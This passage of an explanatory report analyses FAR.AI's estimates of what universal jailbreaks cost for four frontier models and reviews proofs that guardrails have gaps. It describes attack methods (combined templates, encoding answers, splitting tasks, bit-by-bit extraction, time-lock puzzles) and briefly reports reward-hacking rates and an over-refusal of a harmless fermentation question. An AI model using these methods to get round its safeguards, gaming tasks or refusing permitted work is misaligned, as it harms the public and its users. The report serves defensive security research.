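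An independent body could help with that kind of dispute. Since 1988, CERT/CC, a coordination centre for software security, has taken reports of flaws, told the affected companies, given them time to fix the flaws and then published an advisory. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks that would also grade them and publish how long each developer takes to fix them. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency receive reports, reproduce the jailbreaks and test them on other companies' models. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws to CERT/CC, but it depends on developers choosing to take part.

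The final step, the public advisory, would need more care for jailbreaks than for software flaws. A software update usually removes the flaw, so describing the flaw afterwards does little harm to people who have installed the update. But a patch for a jailbreak may block only the reported technique and some of its variants, so a detailed description could help a search program find the variants that still work.

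## FAR.AI's estimate of what a universal jailbreak costs to find

A jailbreak scores higher on both severity scales if it is easy to find. In July 2026, FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for each of four leading models. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) combined common jailbreaking techniques at random and measured how often the combinations worked. They found one universal jailbreak for every $58 spent on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and one for every $278 spent on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,200.

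FAR.AI concluded that the weaker developers could close the gap with defences their competitors already use.

### Building the attacks

The researchers collected 67 techniques, mostly from research papers, public code and online forums, and added a few of their own. They adapted the published prompts instead of copying them, because developers tend to patch the exact wording of popular jailbreaks. Almost none of the techniques work alone, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a podcast interview with FAR.AI's Adam Gleave, so the researchers' program combines several into one template.

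There are more than 100 million valid combinations, and the researchers tested 1,500. The program picked 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer put together the other 500. Neither set was tailored to a particular model.

All 1,500 templates are fixed texts. The researchers left out adaptive attacks because running them for so many templates and requests would have cost too much. Like the earlier search programs, theirs proposes and tests candidates, but it doesn't learn from the results.

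### Judging the answers

The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers would be dangerous whatever the asker's motive, and half openly state a harmful aim. The researchers generated most of the requests with a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, and outside experts reviewed the technical half.

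An answer counted as a success only if three automated checks found that it complied with the request, addressed what the attacker wanted, and contained at least half of the harmful points on a checklist for that request. Simpler scoring would miscount answers from newer models, some of which respond politely to a dangerous request but leave out the dangerous part.

The researchers compared the automated verdicts with human labels for 600 answers. The checks wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers but missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. If they missed that share of every template's successes, a template that really works on a fraction r of requests would have a measured success rate of

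0.764 × r + 0.023 × (1 − r)

To reach 75%, a template would have to work on about 98% of requests. In biology, where the checks missed a third of the harmful answers, even a perfect template would average only 67% and usually fail. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because the checks are likely to miss fewer of the detailed answers that the best templates obtain. Ten biology templates for the older Grok 4.3 did pass the checks. Still, the true number of universal jailbreaks is probably higher than the published one.

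None of the checks measures accuracy. The checklists also come from DeepSeek's own answers, so other models could get credit for repeating its chemistry mistakes.

### Three rounds of testing

Running every template on every request for four models would have taken 2.16 million queries. The researchers instead tested in three rounds, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each template faced eight requests per domain and had to succeed on at least four.
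2. The survivors faced 24 new requests and had to succeed on at least 12.
3. The remaining templates faced all 72 requests. Those that succeeded on at least 54, or 75%, counted as universal jailbreaks for that domain.

The first round took 240,000 queries. A template that works on 75% of requests has a 97% chance of passing it, while one that works on 10% has a 0.5% chance. Luck has little effect on the final count, because a template that works half the time has about a one in 78,000 chance of succeeding on at least 54 of 72 requests, assuming the requests succeed or fail independently.

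### What the search found

| Model | Random templates that were universal (of 1,000) | Expert-guided templates that were universal (of 500) | Average cost by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues say that expert guidance led to roughly ten times as many universal jailbreaks. That figure understates the difference for Gemini, because the expert set was half the size of the random one. A template from the expert set was 12 times as likely to be universal on Grok as one from the random set, and 26 times as likely on Gemini. The expert's templates also tended to work in more domains.

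The expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses as the random search. Across the ten combinations of the two weaker models and five domains, the expert's success rates and those of the random search had a rank correlation of 0.93. Random search therefore seems a good guide to where a model is weak, but it greatly underestimates how often an experienced attacker would succeed.

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, exaggerates when it says that $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. A template had to work in only one domain to count, and neither search found a biology jailbreak for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

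Strict scoring doesn't fully explain the biology result. When the researchers sent the biology requests without a jailbreak, Grok's system blocked more than 80% before the model answered, and Gemini's blocked at least 97%. Both let through nearly all the plain requests about explosives, nuclear material and hacking, leaving the model to refuse them. Gleave says this is partly because everyone started with biology, and partly because dangerous biology is easier to separate from harmless work. Chemical weapons are harder to filter, for example, because their names appear in international treaties, and the secret part, how to manufacture them, overlaps with ordinary industrial chemistry.

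Fable 5's system blocked every plain request in all five domains. Sol's system blocked most plain requests about biology and hacking but few in the other domains, where Sol's resistance must therefore depend more on the model's own refusals or on checks of its answers.

Without a jailbreak, no model answered any of the 180 openly malicious requests, even when the researchers asked ten times. Grok answered 15 of the 180 technical requests, and the other models answered at most one each. With a jailbreak, the researchers got answers to the openly malicious requests almost as easily as to the technical ones. Gleave suspects that developers don't bother to protect against stated malice because attackers can rephrase their requests. He thinks this protection would be easy to add and would matter more in long projects, where it is harder to keep hiding the purpose.

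### From success rates to dollars

If a share p of the candidate templates are universal and an attacker tries them in random order, the first success takes 1/p tries on average:

- Grok 4.5: 1,000 ÷ 63 ≈ 16 tries
- Gemini 3.1 Pro: 1,000 ÷ 18 ≈ 56 tries

At $58 and $278 per success, this works out at about $3.65 per candidate for Grok and $5 for Gemini. An unlucky attacker would pay more. For a 95% chance of at least one success, the attacker needs n tries, where

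(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

That is 46 tries on Grok and 165 on Gemini, or about $170 and $825.

The same equation gives a bound for the two models with no successes. If p were above 0.3%, the chance of finding nothing in 1,000 tries would be less than 5%. So, with 95% confidence, a success would take at least 334 tries on average, about 21 times as many as for Grok and six times as many as for Gemini.

*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* states the difference in dollars, which makes it sound much larger. $14,200 for 334 tries is about $43 per try, more than eight times the $5 for Gemini. At $5 per try, the bound would be about $1,700. On this simple calculation, much of the hundredfold gap comes from the assumed cost of each try, not from how rarely the tries succeed.

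The $14,200 bound also applies to the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, so a particular attacker could spend less. Timm and colleagues write that if a universal jailbreak exists, they are 95% confident an attacker would have to spend at least that much to find it. But even if only 0.3% of candidates worked, an attacker would have a 26% chance of finding a working one within the first 100.

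### FAR.AI's own estimator

The technical report also contains a more elaborate estimate. It assumes that the attacker tries each candidate on eight requests and, if it succeeds on at least half, confirms it on a total of 103. The expected cost is

cost = price per attempt × attempts per candidate × candidates per success × redundancy

The average number of attempts per candidate is 8 + s × (103 − 8), where s is the share of candidates that pass the first test. If s is 10%, the average is 17.5 instead of 103. It takes 103 attempts to distinguish reliably between a template that works on 75% of requests and one that works on 85%. No domain in the test set has that many requests, so the researchers calculated the number of attempts for this confirmation step without running it.

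| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 |
| Biological | None found | None found |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 |

An attacker who skips the first test and confirms every candidate would pay far more, $719 to $954 for Grok and $1,900 to $6,200 for Gemini.

The models rank in the same order in all these calculations, as the researchers emphasise, but the order of the domains changes. FAR.AI's announcement calls cyber Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak, which is presumably the money spent divided by the number of jailbreaks found. In the table, however, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed.

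The redundancy term is meant to correct for similar templates. Suppose n templates succeed, all count equally, and any two have an overlap of ρ, which is 0 if they share no techniques and 1 if they share them all. The correction is then

redundancy = 1 + (n − 1) × ρ

With ten successful templates, an overlap of 0.2 between their sets of techniques multiplies the estimated cost by 2.8, and complete overlap multiplies it by 10. The researchers reason that ten versions of one idea are harder to find than ten different ideas, just as one slightly larger needle in a haystack is harder to find than ten scattered needles.

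That reasoning doesn't work for a random search. If ten of 1,000 candidates work, each random pick has a 1% chance of success, however similar the ten are. If all 1,000 work, the attacker's first try succeeds, but with an overlap of 0.2 the formula gives an estimate of about 200 candidates. The correction may also explain why the estimated cost falls as the threshold for universality rises, even though a more reliable template should be harder to find. Fewer templates pass the stricter threshold, so there is less redundancy to correct for.

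It is still useful for a developer to know how much the 448 universal jailbreaks for Grok overlap. If most of them rely on a few shared ideas, a few good patches might stop most of them.

The $14,200 bound is also puzzling because it is the same for all four models in biology, even though the formula includes each model's own price. It also stays the same whether the attacker first tests candidates on eight requests or tests them on 103 from the start. The figure looks like a common cap rather than an estimate for Fable 5 or Sol, so the number of tries is a safer basis for comparison.

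### What the price leaves out

The estimates cover only what the developer charges for using the attacked model. They exclude the cost of running the automated judges, building the search program and replacing any accounts an attacker might lose. FAR.AI acknowledges that its figures are a relative measure of difficulty for someone who already has its tools.

Gleave doesn't think account bans currently add much to the cost, because resellers make it easy to get another account. He would like developers to require a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts expensive without forcing users to identify themselves. Suppose a developer banned an account after every 50 attempts and kept a $100 deposit each time. A search of 16 candidates with 17.5 attempts each would use up six accounts and cost $600 in deposits, about ten times the average cost of finding a jailbreak for Grok.

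Other attackers would pay less than the estimates. Someone with the expert's list would need 1.3 tries on average to break Grok, and someone who copied a working template from a forum would not need to search.

### Attackers and the weakest model

FAR.AI argues that the security of the whole industry depends on its weakest model, because an attacker whom one model refuses can go to the next. In terms of cost,

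cost to the attacker = the lowest cost among all models that can do the job

On the July figures, the lowest cost of finding a universal jailbreak for any of these models is $58, for Grok. Making Fable 5 ten times harder to jailbreak wouldn't change that minimum. Fixing only Grok would raise it to $278, the cost for Gemini. Fixing Gemini as well would raise it to the cost of breaking one of the two strongest models, which is unknown.

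The leaderboard's first version doesn't include open-weight models, which are an obvious next choice for an attacker. Gleave says FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. Davies also found them much easier to compromise than closed models. Gleave expects that if every US developer matched the best safeguards, the remaining misuse would move to open-weight models, most of which come from China.

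The argument applies best to knowledge that many models share, such as how to make long-established explosives. It is weaker where the attacker needs a very capable model. F5's *AI Insights August 2026* (2026), from a company that sells security products, ranked Fable 5 first in both security and capability when it entered the index. If only Fable 5 can do a task, Grok's weaknesses don't help the attacker, and making Fable 5 harder to jailbreak does raise the attacker's cost.

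Trying models from several companies also carries risks for attackers. FAR.AI describes a race in which they may find a vulnerable model, settle for something less severe, or attract enough attention for a security team to catch them. But each company sees only the attempts on its own models, so an attacker who spreads attempts over four companies is harder to spot.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

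Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. Under version 1.0, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no known or easily found version of the listed jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons capable of mass casualties. If a model fails the standard, attackers can break it with techniques that competitors already block. A model that meets the standard may still be insecure, because the standard leaves out many kinds of attack. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems.

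A model could do well on the leaderboard and still be fairly easy to misuse. If hundreds of templates each worked on 70% of requests, the leaderboard would show no universal jailbreaks. The leaderboard also doesn't measure how often a model refuses harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score.

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, most of which resemble ones that Anthropic or OpenAI already uses:

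- A monitor reads the model's reasoning before the user gets an answer. This can reveal harmful intent even when the answer itself is encoded or disguised.
- Probes look for signs of danger in the model's internal calculations.
- Separate filters for requests and answers should be able to read common encodings and text in images, and should consider the whole conversation.
- Training teaches the model that a user's message can't override the developer's instructions.

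They also advise developers to test combinations of techniques.

If Gleave could choose only one layer, he would monitor the whole exchange and force the model to reason before answering. He finds it easy to jailbreak a model but hard to keep the harmful thing it is about to do out of its reasoning. His second choice is training the model to reason about whether to refuse. He likes probes less as an extra layer because they depend on the same internal calculations as the model's own refusals and may fail at the same time. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks let 1% through if their misses are independent, but 10% if they miss the same attacks.

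The leaderboard doesn't show which layers made the difference, because the researchers compared complete products from four companies and didn't switch individual defences on and off. Cisco, which sells AI security products, provides a more direct comparison of the older Grok 4.1 Fast with and without reasoning. Attacks spread over several messages had a success rate nearly 45 percentage points lower with reasoning on. But reasoning alone can't be enough, because Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's test while running at its highest reasoning setting.

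### Whether the gap is fixable

FAR.AI says every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack for which defences already exist. The best evidence for this is that four models from two companies, including the older Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, withstood all 1,500 templates. Grok and Gemini were also much harder to jailbreak in biology than in other areas, which suggests their developers can build effective safeguards when they make them a priority.

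Grok's recent history supports this. The expert-guided templates included ten universal jailbreaks in biology for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more. SpaceXAI seems to have fixed the problem only in biology.

Gleave says developers also react differently to FAR.AI's reports. One may treat a universal jailbreak as an emergency, while another says fixing it isn't on its roadmap. He sees the problem as mainly one of engineering and business, but says new safeguards take about a year of refinement before they are ready for general use. After a decade of expecting attackers to keep their advantage, he now thinks defenders can win when the attacker needs detailed help over many messages.

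The leaderboard supports only the claim that developers can stop fixed templates built from common techniques. FAR.AI says it held some attacks back, so a perfect score doesn't cover every attack it knows. AISI, which had more information than an ordinary attacker, often jailbroke GPT-5.6 Sol within hours. Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks to jailbreak Anthropic's or OpenAI's models.

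Cisco's results show how much a fixed test can miss. It tested 15 models with single prompts and then with attacks that continued over several messages:

| Model | Single prompt | Several messages |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% |

The two models looked almost equally safe in the first test, but in the second, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded more than twice as often as attacks on the other model. The success rates of attacks on Gemini 3 Pro and on Grok 4.1 Fast without reasoning rose by over 54 percentage points. FAR.AI's templates sometimes included a follow-up message, but its wording was fixed in advance.

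Models can also give dangerous help without a universal jailbreak. In *AI Safety Can Be Lied To*, Brinsa (2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office ran four covert tests on ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok and obtained information it considered viable for planning attacks. Brinsa says the chatbots refused at first.

The effect on harmless users is another reason for caution. FAR.AI says developers can meet the standard by copying existing defences, but Fable 5's defences have a wide safety margin, so they also catch some harmless requests. When Gleave asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it treated this as a biology question and passed it to Opus. He thinks wide margins can work for biology but not for hacking, because malicious programs can closely resemble ordinary system software and AI companies earn much of their money from programmers. Google and SpaceXAI could probably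 block most of FAR.AI's cyber templates, but nobody has measured how many legitimate requests they would also block.

### Replies and later results

FAR.AI gave the companies an unredacted version before publishing, so they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, objected that the results are not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because jailbreaks vary in severity. Anthropic credited its sustained investment in safeguards.

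Shah is right that a count of jailbreaks gives them all equal weight. One of the six cyber topics in the technical half of the test set is denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic. Tom's Hardware cites these as a case where a jailbreak adds little, because criminals can already buy such attacks as a service. But his objection isn't enough to dismiss the result, since a template had to get detailed answers to at least three quarters of the requests in a whole domain.

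F5's index also ranked Grok 4.5 last when the model was added in August, so a second organisation found the same models at the top and bottom. Both of the weaker developers have since released new models, including Grok 4.7 and Gemini 4 Argon. Gray Swan's tracker (2026) covers these two models. Gray Swan pays for the evaluations itself, though it also does private testing for AI developers.

The tracker's results only partly match FAR.AI's ranking. Gemini 4 Argon did best against prompt injection. On reward hacking, where a model cheats to get a good score on a task, iAfrica reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places, while Grok 4.7 cheated 50.9% of the time and Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. Neither measure shows whether Google or SpaceXAI has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI reported.

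The obvious way to find out is to run FAR.AI's search on the new models. Repeating the same 1,500 templates wouldn't be enough, because developers who received the unredacted report could have trained their filters on its examples. FAR.AI could instead draw 1,000 new combinations from the more than 100 million possible. If Grok's success rate were still 6.3%, about 63 of them would work, whereas a model with a true rate below 0.1% would probably yield one or none.

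## The proof that some prompt defeats any fixed set of guardrails

A search that finds no universal jailbreak, like FAR.AI's on Claude Fable 5, leaves open whether one exists. In *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025), Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), used mathematical logic to address a broader question. He concluded that for any finite set of guardrails, some harmful prompt gets past it. The journal IEEE Security & Privacy published his article in May 2026, and NIST announced the result on 9 June, the day Anthropic released Fable 5.

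### What counts as a finite set of guardrails

Vassilev defines guardrails broadly to include filters on requests and answers, cleaning of training data, safety training, monitoring, and limits on the tools a model can use. A policy sorts all possible prompts into acceptable and forbidden ones, and the guardrails enforce it.

Vassilev models all these guardrails as a "checker", a program C that receives a statement T and a proposed proof p:

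C(T, p) = 1 if T is true and p is a proof of T that the checker can verify

T could be "the policy forbids this prompt", for example.

A set of guardrails is finite if it contains a limited number of rules, as every real system does. A single rule can cover infinitely many prompts, for example by blocking every prompt over 1,000 characters, so being finite isn't a weakness in itself. Updating the guardrails produces a new finite set, so the theorem applies again after every patch.

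### The argument step by step

In 1931, the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent, finite set of mathematical rules can prove every true mathematical statement. Vassilev adapts a 1974 version by Gregory Chaitin, which is about the length of computer programs:

1. The policy forbids infinitely many prompts. An attacker can always add harmless text to a forbidden prompt to get a longer forbidden prompt, so there is no longest one.
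2. Pick a number n. Only finitely many programs are n bits long or shorter, and each outputs at most one prompt. There must therefore be forbidden prompts that no program this short can output. For such a prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is true.
3. Suppose the checker could verify a proof of that statement for some forbidden prompt. Someone could then write a program that goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, and outputs the first prompt for which the checker accepts a proof.
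4. This search program is short. It needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed number of bits for everything else. If the fixed part takes 10,000 bits and n is 20,000, the program is about 10,015 bits long.
5. The program would therefore output a prompt that, according to the proof, no program of its length can output. This is a contradiction, so the checker can't verify such a proof for any forbidden prompt.

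Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system release harmful information.

### A statement about length, not harm

That conclusion doesn't follow from the proof. The statement the checker can't verify is about how long a program must be to output a prompt, and a filter can recognise a request for a bomb recipe without proving anything about program length.

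No jailbreak gets past a filter that blocks every prompt, but such a filter can't prove Chaitin's statements about program length either. The theorem therefore applies even to a filter that nobody can evade, so it doesn't prove that every filter can be evaded.

Step 3 also has a problem. The search program goes through the forbidden prompts, so it needs a reliable way to recognise them. A developer who had such a method could use it as a perfect filter. The program could go through all possible prompts instead, but then the argument would have nothing to do with harm.

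*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) makes a more convincing version of the claim, about programs that an AI agent tries to run. It argues that no guardrail can block every dangerous program without also blocking some harmless ones. This accounts for false positives, so a guardrail that blocks everything is not a counterexample. The paper also shows that a finite blocklist must miss some dangerous programs, because there are infinitely many of them.

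Vassilev offers a second theorem for real models, which accept only prompts of limited length. But a length limit makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of the forbidden ones would be a perfect filter. Nobody could compile that list, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ prompts of just ten tokens. Vassilev says that Earth doesn't have the resources to test every prompt that fits into a modern model. These practical limits are a good reason to expect gaps in filters, but they don't make a perfect filter logically impossible.

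The paper's informal argument about language is stronger than either theorem. Vassilev points out that a request to show how people break banks' encryption could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. If a student and a thief send the same words, a filter that checks only those words has to treat them alike, so it will either refuse the student or help the thief.

### Logic and statistical filters

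One objection to using Gödel's theorem here is that a classifier only estimates how likely a prompt is to be harmful and doesn't prove anything. Vassilev's general answer in his paper is that every decision an AI system makes is a computation, so one can treat truth and verification as strings and algorithms whatever the system's design.

He is right that a classifier is an algorithm, but that doesn't make it a proof checker. It can correctly block a harmful prompt without proof that the prompt is harmful. The developer also decides what happens in doubtful cases. If the filter blocks everything it can't clear, the undecidable cases become false positives instead of jailbreaks. Anthropic's safety margin is a limited version of this approach. Those false positives may themselves be a safety problem, and *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) asks what follows if a cautious guardrail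 excludes something people need for safety. For example, a security team might be unable to get help fixing a vulnerability.

Randomness doesn't remove the limits either. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. Pérez-Acle points out that even if an AI agent writes programs at random, each finished program is fixed, so the gatekeeper faces the same problem. It can confirm that a program breaks a rule such as "never open the safe" by watching it do so, but no method can confirm the safety of every program that will never break the rule.

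Pérez-Acle calls this a worst-case result. In simulations with 2.2 million random programs, the difficulty rarely arose, but programs written to defeat the gatekeeper always caused it. Its rarity among random programs is therefore little reassurance to developers whose opponents design prompts to defeat guardrails. A time limit makes every rule checkable, but for some programs a checker that is never wrong has to run for nearly the whole limit.

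Another objection is that people are finite too, so human reviewers must have the same blind spots. *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) accepts this but argues that it makes the limit more general, not less relevant. It adds that combining a language model with a verifier only moves the blind spots elsewhere. Even if so, the limit doesn't help a developer choose between a careless filter, an excellent one and a human expert, because it applies equally to all three.

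### Behaviours that training makes rare

Other researchers had already derived limits from more specific assumptions about models and filters. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) considers a model without a separate filter. It shows that if training makes a bad behaviour rare but doesn't remove it, some prompt can bring it back.

They describe a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part with weight α and a well-behaved part with weight 1 − α. The theorem applies only if α is above zero, the bad part behaves badly whatever the prompt, and its text differs enough from that of the good part. If each sentence provides at least β units of evidence for telling the two apart, there is a prompt that makes the model behave almost like the bad part, with a length in sentences of

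length = (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) ÷ β

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour score, on a scale from −1 to 1, must come to the bad part's. Suppose log(1/α) is 20, so that the bad part has a weight of about two in a billion, while β is 10 and ε is 0.1. The prompt then needs only 2.4 sentences. Making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only 0.7 sentences.

These values are within the ranges Wolf and colleagues estimated for Llama models. In an experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, they prompted the model with text sampled from a version trained to be disagreeable. Their theory predicted a change after about three sentences, close to what they observed. Protective text at the start delayed the change by about one sentence.

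The estimates also suggest that safety training might make bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. β was about five times larger for the safety-trained model than for the one without safety training, and a larger β means a shorter prompt is enough to bring out the bad behaviour. Wolf and colleagues leave this as a conjecture, because they couldn't extract the bad part of a real model and used a separately trained model in its place.

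The result is closer to a universal jailbreak than Vassilev's, because the prompt changes the model's general behaviour instead of obtaining one answer. But being disagreeable is much easier than giving correct instructions for a weapon. An input filter might also detect a prompt full of text typical of the bad behaviour. If developers remove all dangerous knowledge from the training data, α may be zero for that knowledge, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

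### Filtering by meaning

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether a filter can enforce rules about what a text means. They started with Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour is acceptable. They conceded that this doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory, but pointed to the long struggle to detect malware as a sign that the problem is hard in practice.

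The second result also covers texts of limited length. Suppose a user can ask the model to encode its answer in any reversible way, and the filter sees only the encoded answer. Any harmless-looking text could then be an encoded harmful one. If the filter must block a harmful text in every encoding the user might know, it has to allow everything or block everything.

The key conditions are that the model can follow any such instruction and that the filter doesn't have the code. Real models make mistakes with complicated encodings, although tools for running programs reduce that problem. Glukhov and colleagues also acknowledge that their strict result doesn't cover a filter that checks the request and answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier later did. Such a filter may receive the encoding instructions, but it still has to interpret them correctly.

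A user can also split a harmful task into harmless parts and ask for each in a separate conversation. No filter that checks conversations one at a time has access to the whole task. But the user must know how the parts fit together, which an amateur may not.

In the most extreme case, the model is allowed to give only two answers, and the user extracts a forbidden text one bit at a time. A text of 1,000 characters at eight bits each would take 8,000 questions, each in a new conversation. The attack is possible in theory, but a developer who monitors accounts would have many chances to notice it.

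### Filters weaker than the model

Most filters use far less computing power than the model they protect. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) showed how this can make a filter fail, using time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve. If a harmful instruction is hidden in a puzzle that takes 500,000 steps to solve, a model that can run for a million steps can solve it and read the instruction, but a filter limited to 10,000 steps can't.

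Ball and colleagues proved that, for any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, one can construct a model and a set of harmful prompts that no filter much faster than the model can distinguish from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, as cryptographers generally believe. More importantly, it shows only that some models have this weakness. Ball and colleagues admit that their model may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before, such as the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum blockchain.

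The prompt result also does not rule out an output filter, which could still block a harmful answer after the model has solved the puzzle. Ball and colleagues prove a separate theorem about output filters, which holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model. But this theorem concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a complicated business plan that quietly excludes certain customers. They note that output filtering is trivial where harm is easy to recognise, so the theorem is less relevant to a plain bomb recipe.

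The paper concludes that filters outside a model can't make it safe without access to its internal workings. Anthropic's probes have that access, so the result doesn't apply to them, though this doesn't prove that they work. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presented the mathematics as showing that systems with filters can never be completely safe. The paper's 2026 conference title, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*, is more modest than its original title.

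### From existence to cost

Filters could still be useful even if a flawless proof showed that every one of them has a gap. An attacker who tries every key is also guaranteed to break 128-bit encryption eventually, but at a trillion guesses a second this would take more than 10¹⁸ years on average, so people still rely on it. Filters are not guaranteed to be similarly hard to break, and the only way to estimate the cost of breaking one is to try. Vassilev's theorem applies equally to all four models in FAR.AI's test, but finding a universal jailbreak cost $58 for one of them and an unknown amount for two others.

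The prompt that gets through may also be of little use for anything else. Compare these two claims:

- For every filter, there is a prompt that gets past it.
- For every filter, there is a template that gets harmful answers to at least 75% of the requests in an area.

The first can be true even if the second is false, because a filter might have a single gap that lets through one answer to one question. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* says that finding the prompt is the only requirement, but one prompt may not be enough for a long project.

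Nor does the theorem show how long a jailbreak lasts. Suppose attackers start looking for a new one as soon as the developer fixes the last. The share of time during which they have a working jailbreak is

share = time to fix ÷ (time to find + time to fix)

If finding a jailbreak takes 100 hours and fixing it takes ten hours, attackers have a working jailbreak 9% of the time. If finding one takes ten hours and fixing it takes ten days, they have one 96% of the time. Another jailbreak always exists in both cases, but the second service is far less safe. Attackers who keep several jailbreaks in reserve would do better than the formula suggests.

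### Testing, updating and recovering

Vassilev doesn't conclude that developers should give up on filters. His proof contains no method for finding a jailbreak, and he thinks this leaves defenders room to make the search harder. According to NIST, his proposal has three parts:

- Red teams constantly look for new adversarial prompts before attackers find them.
- Developers keep updating the guardrails to block what the red teams discover.
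- Organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

The aim is to reach a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". Attackers would then need zero-day exploits, which use flaws that nobody else knows about. Vassilev says that finding these in traditional software has often taken the resources of a state, but that AI systems are harder to protect because they accept ordinary language.

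None of this depends on Gödel's work. Anthropic was already relying on rapid retraining in 2025. Glukhov and colleagues had also recommended treating harmful output as a security problem, by controlling access and monitoring users. Nancy Wang of the password company 1Password, quoted in Help Net Security, wants every change to a model or its instructions to automatically trigger a set of test attacks.

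The comparison with an attacker's resources needs some care, because attackers can share what they find. A search that costs $100,000 is too expensive for most individuals, but if 1,000 people split the bill, each pays $100. For attackers who want money, a search is worthwhile if

value per use × uses per day × days until the fix > cost of the search

If 20 people use a jailbreak once a day and each use is worth $50, the jailbreak earns $10,000 if it is fixed after ten days but $1,000 if it is fixed after one. A faster fix can therefore make a $5,000 search unprofitable even if the filter is no harder to beat. Vassilev warns that a weakness in one company's system soon becomes a way into others that share it, so fast fixes work best if companies tell one another about new jailbreaks.

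Neither faster fixes nor recovery does much against someone who needs only one dangerous answer. A company can cut off an AI agent's access and restore damaged files from a backup, but it can't take back weapons instructions that someone has already copied.
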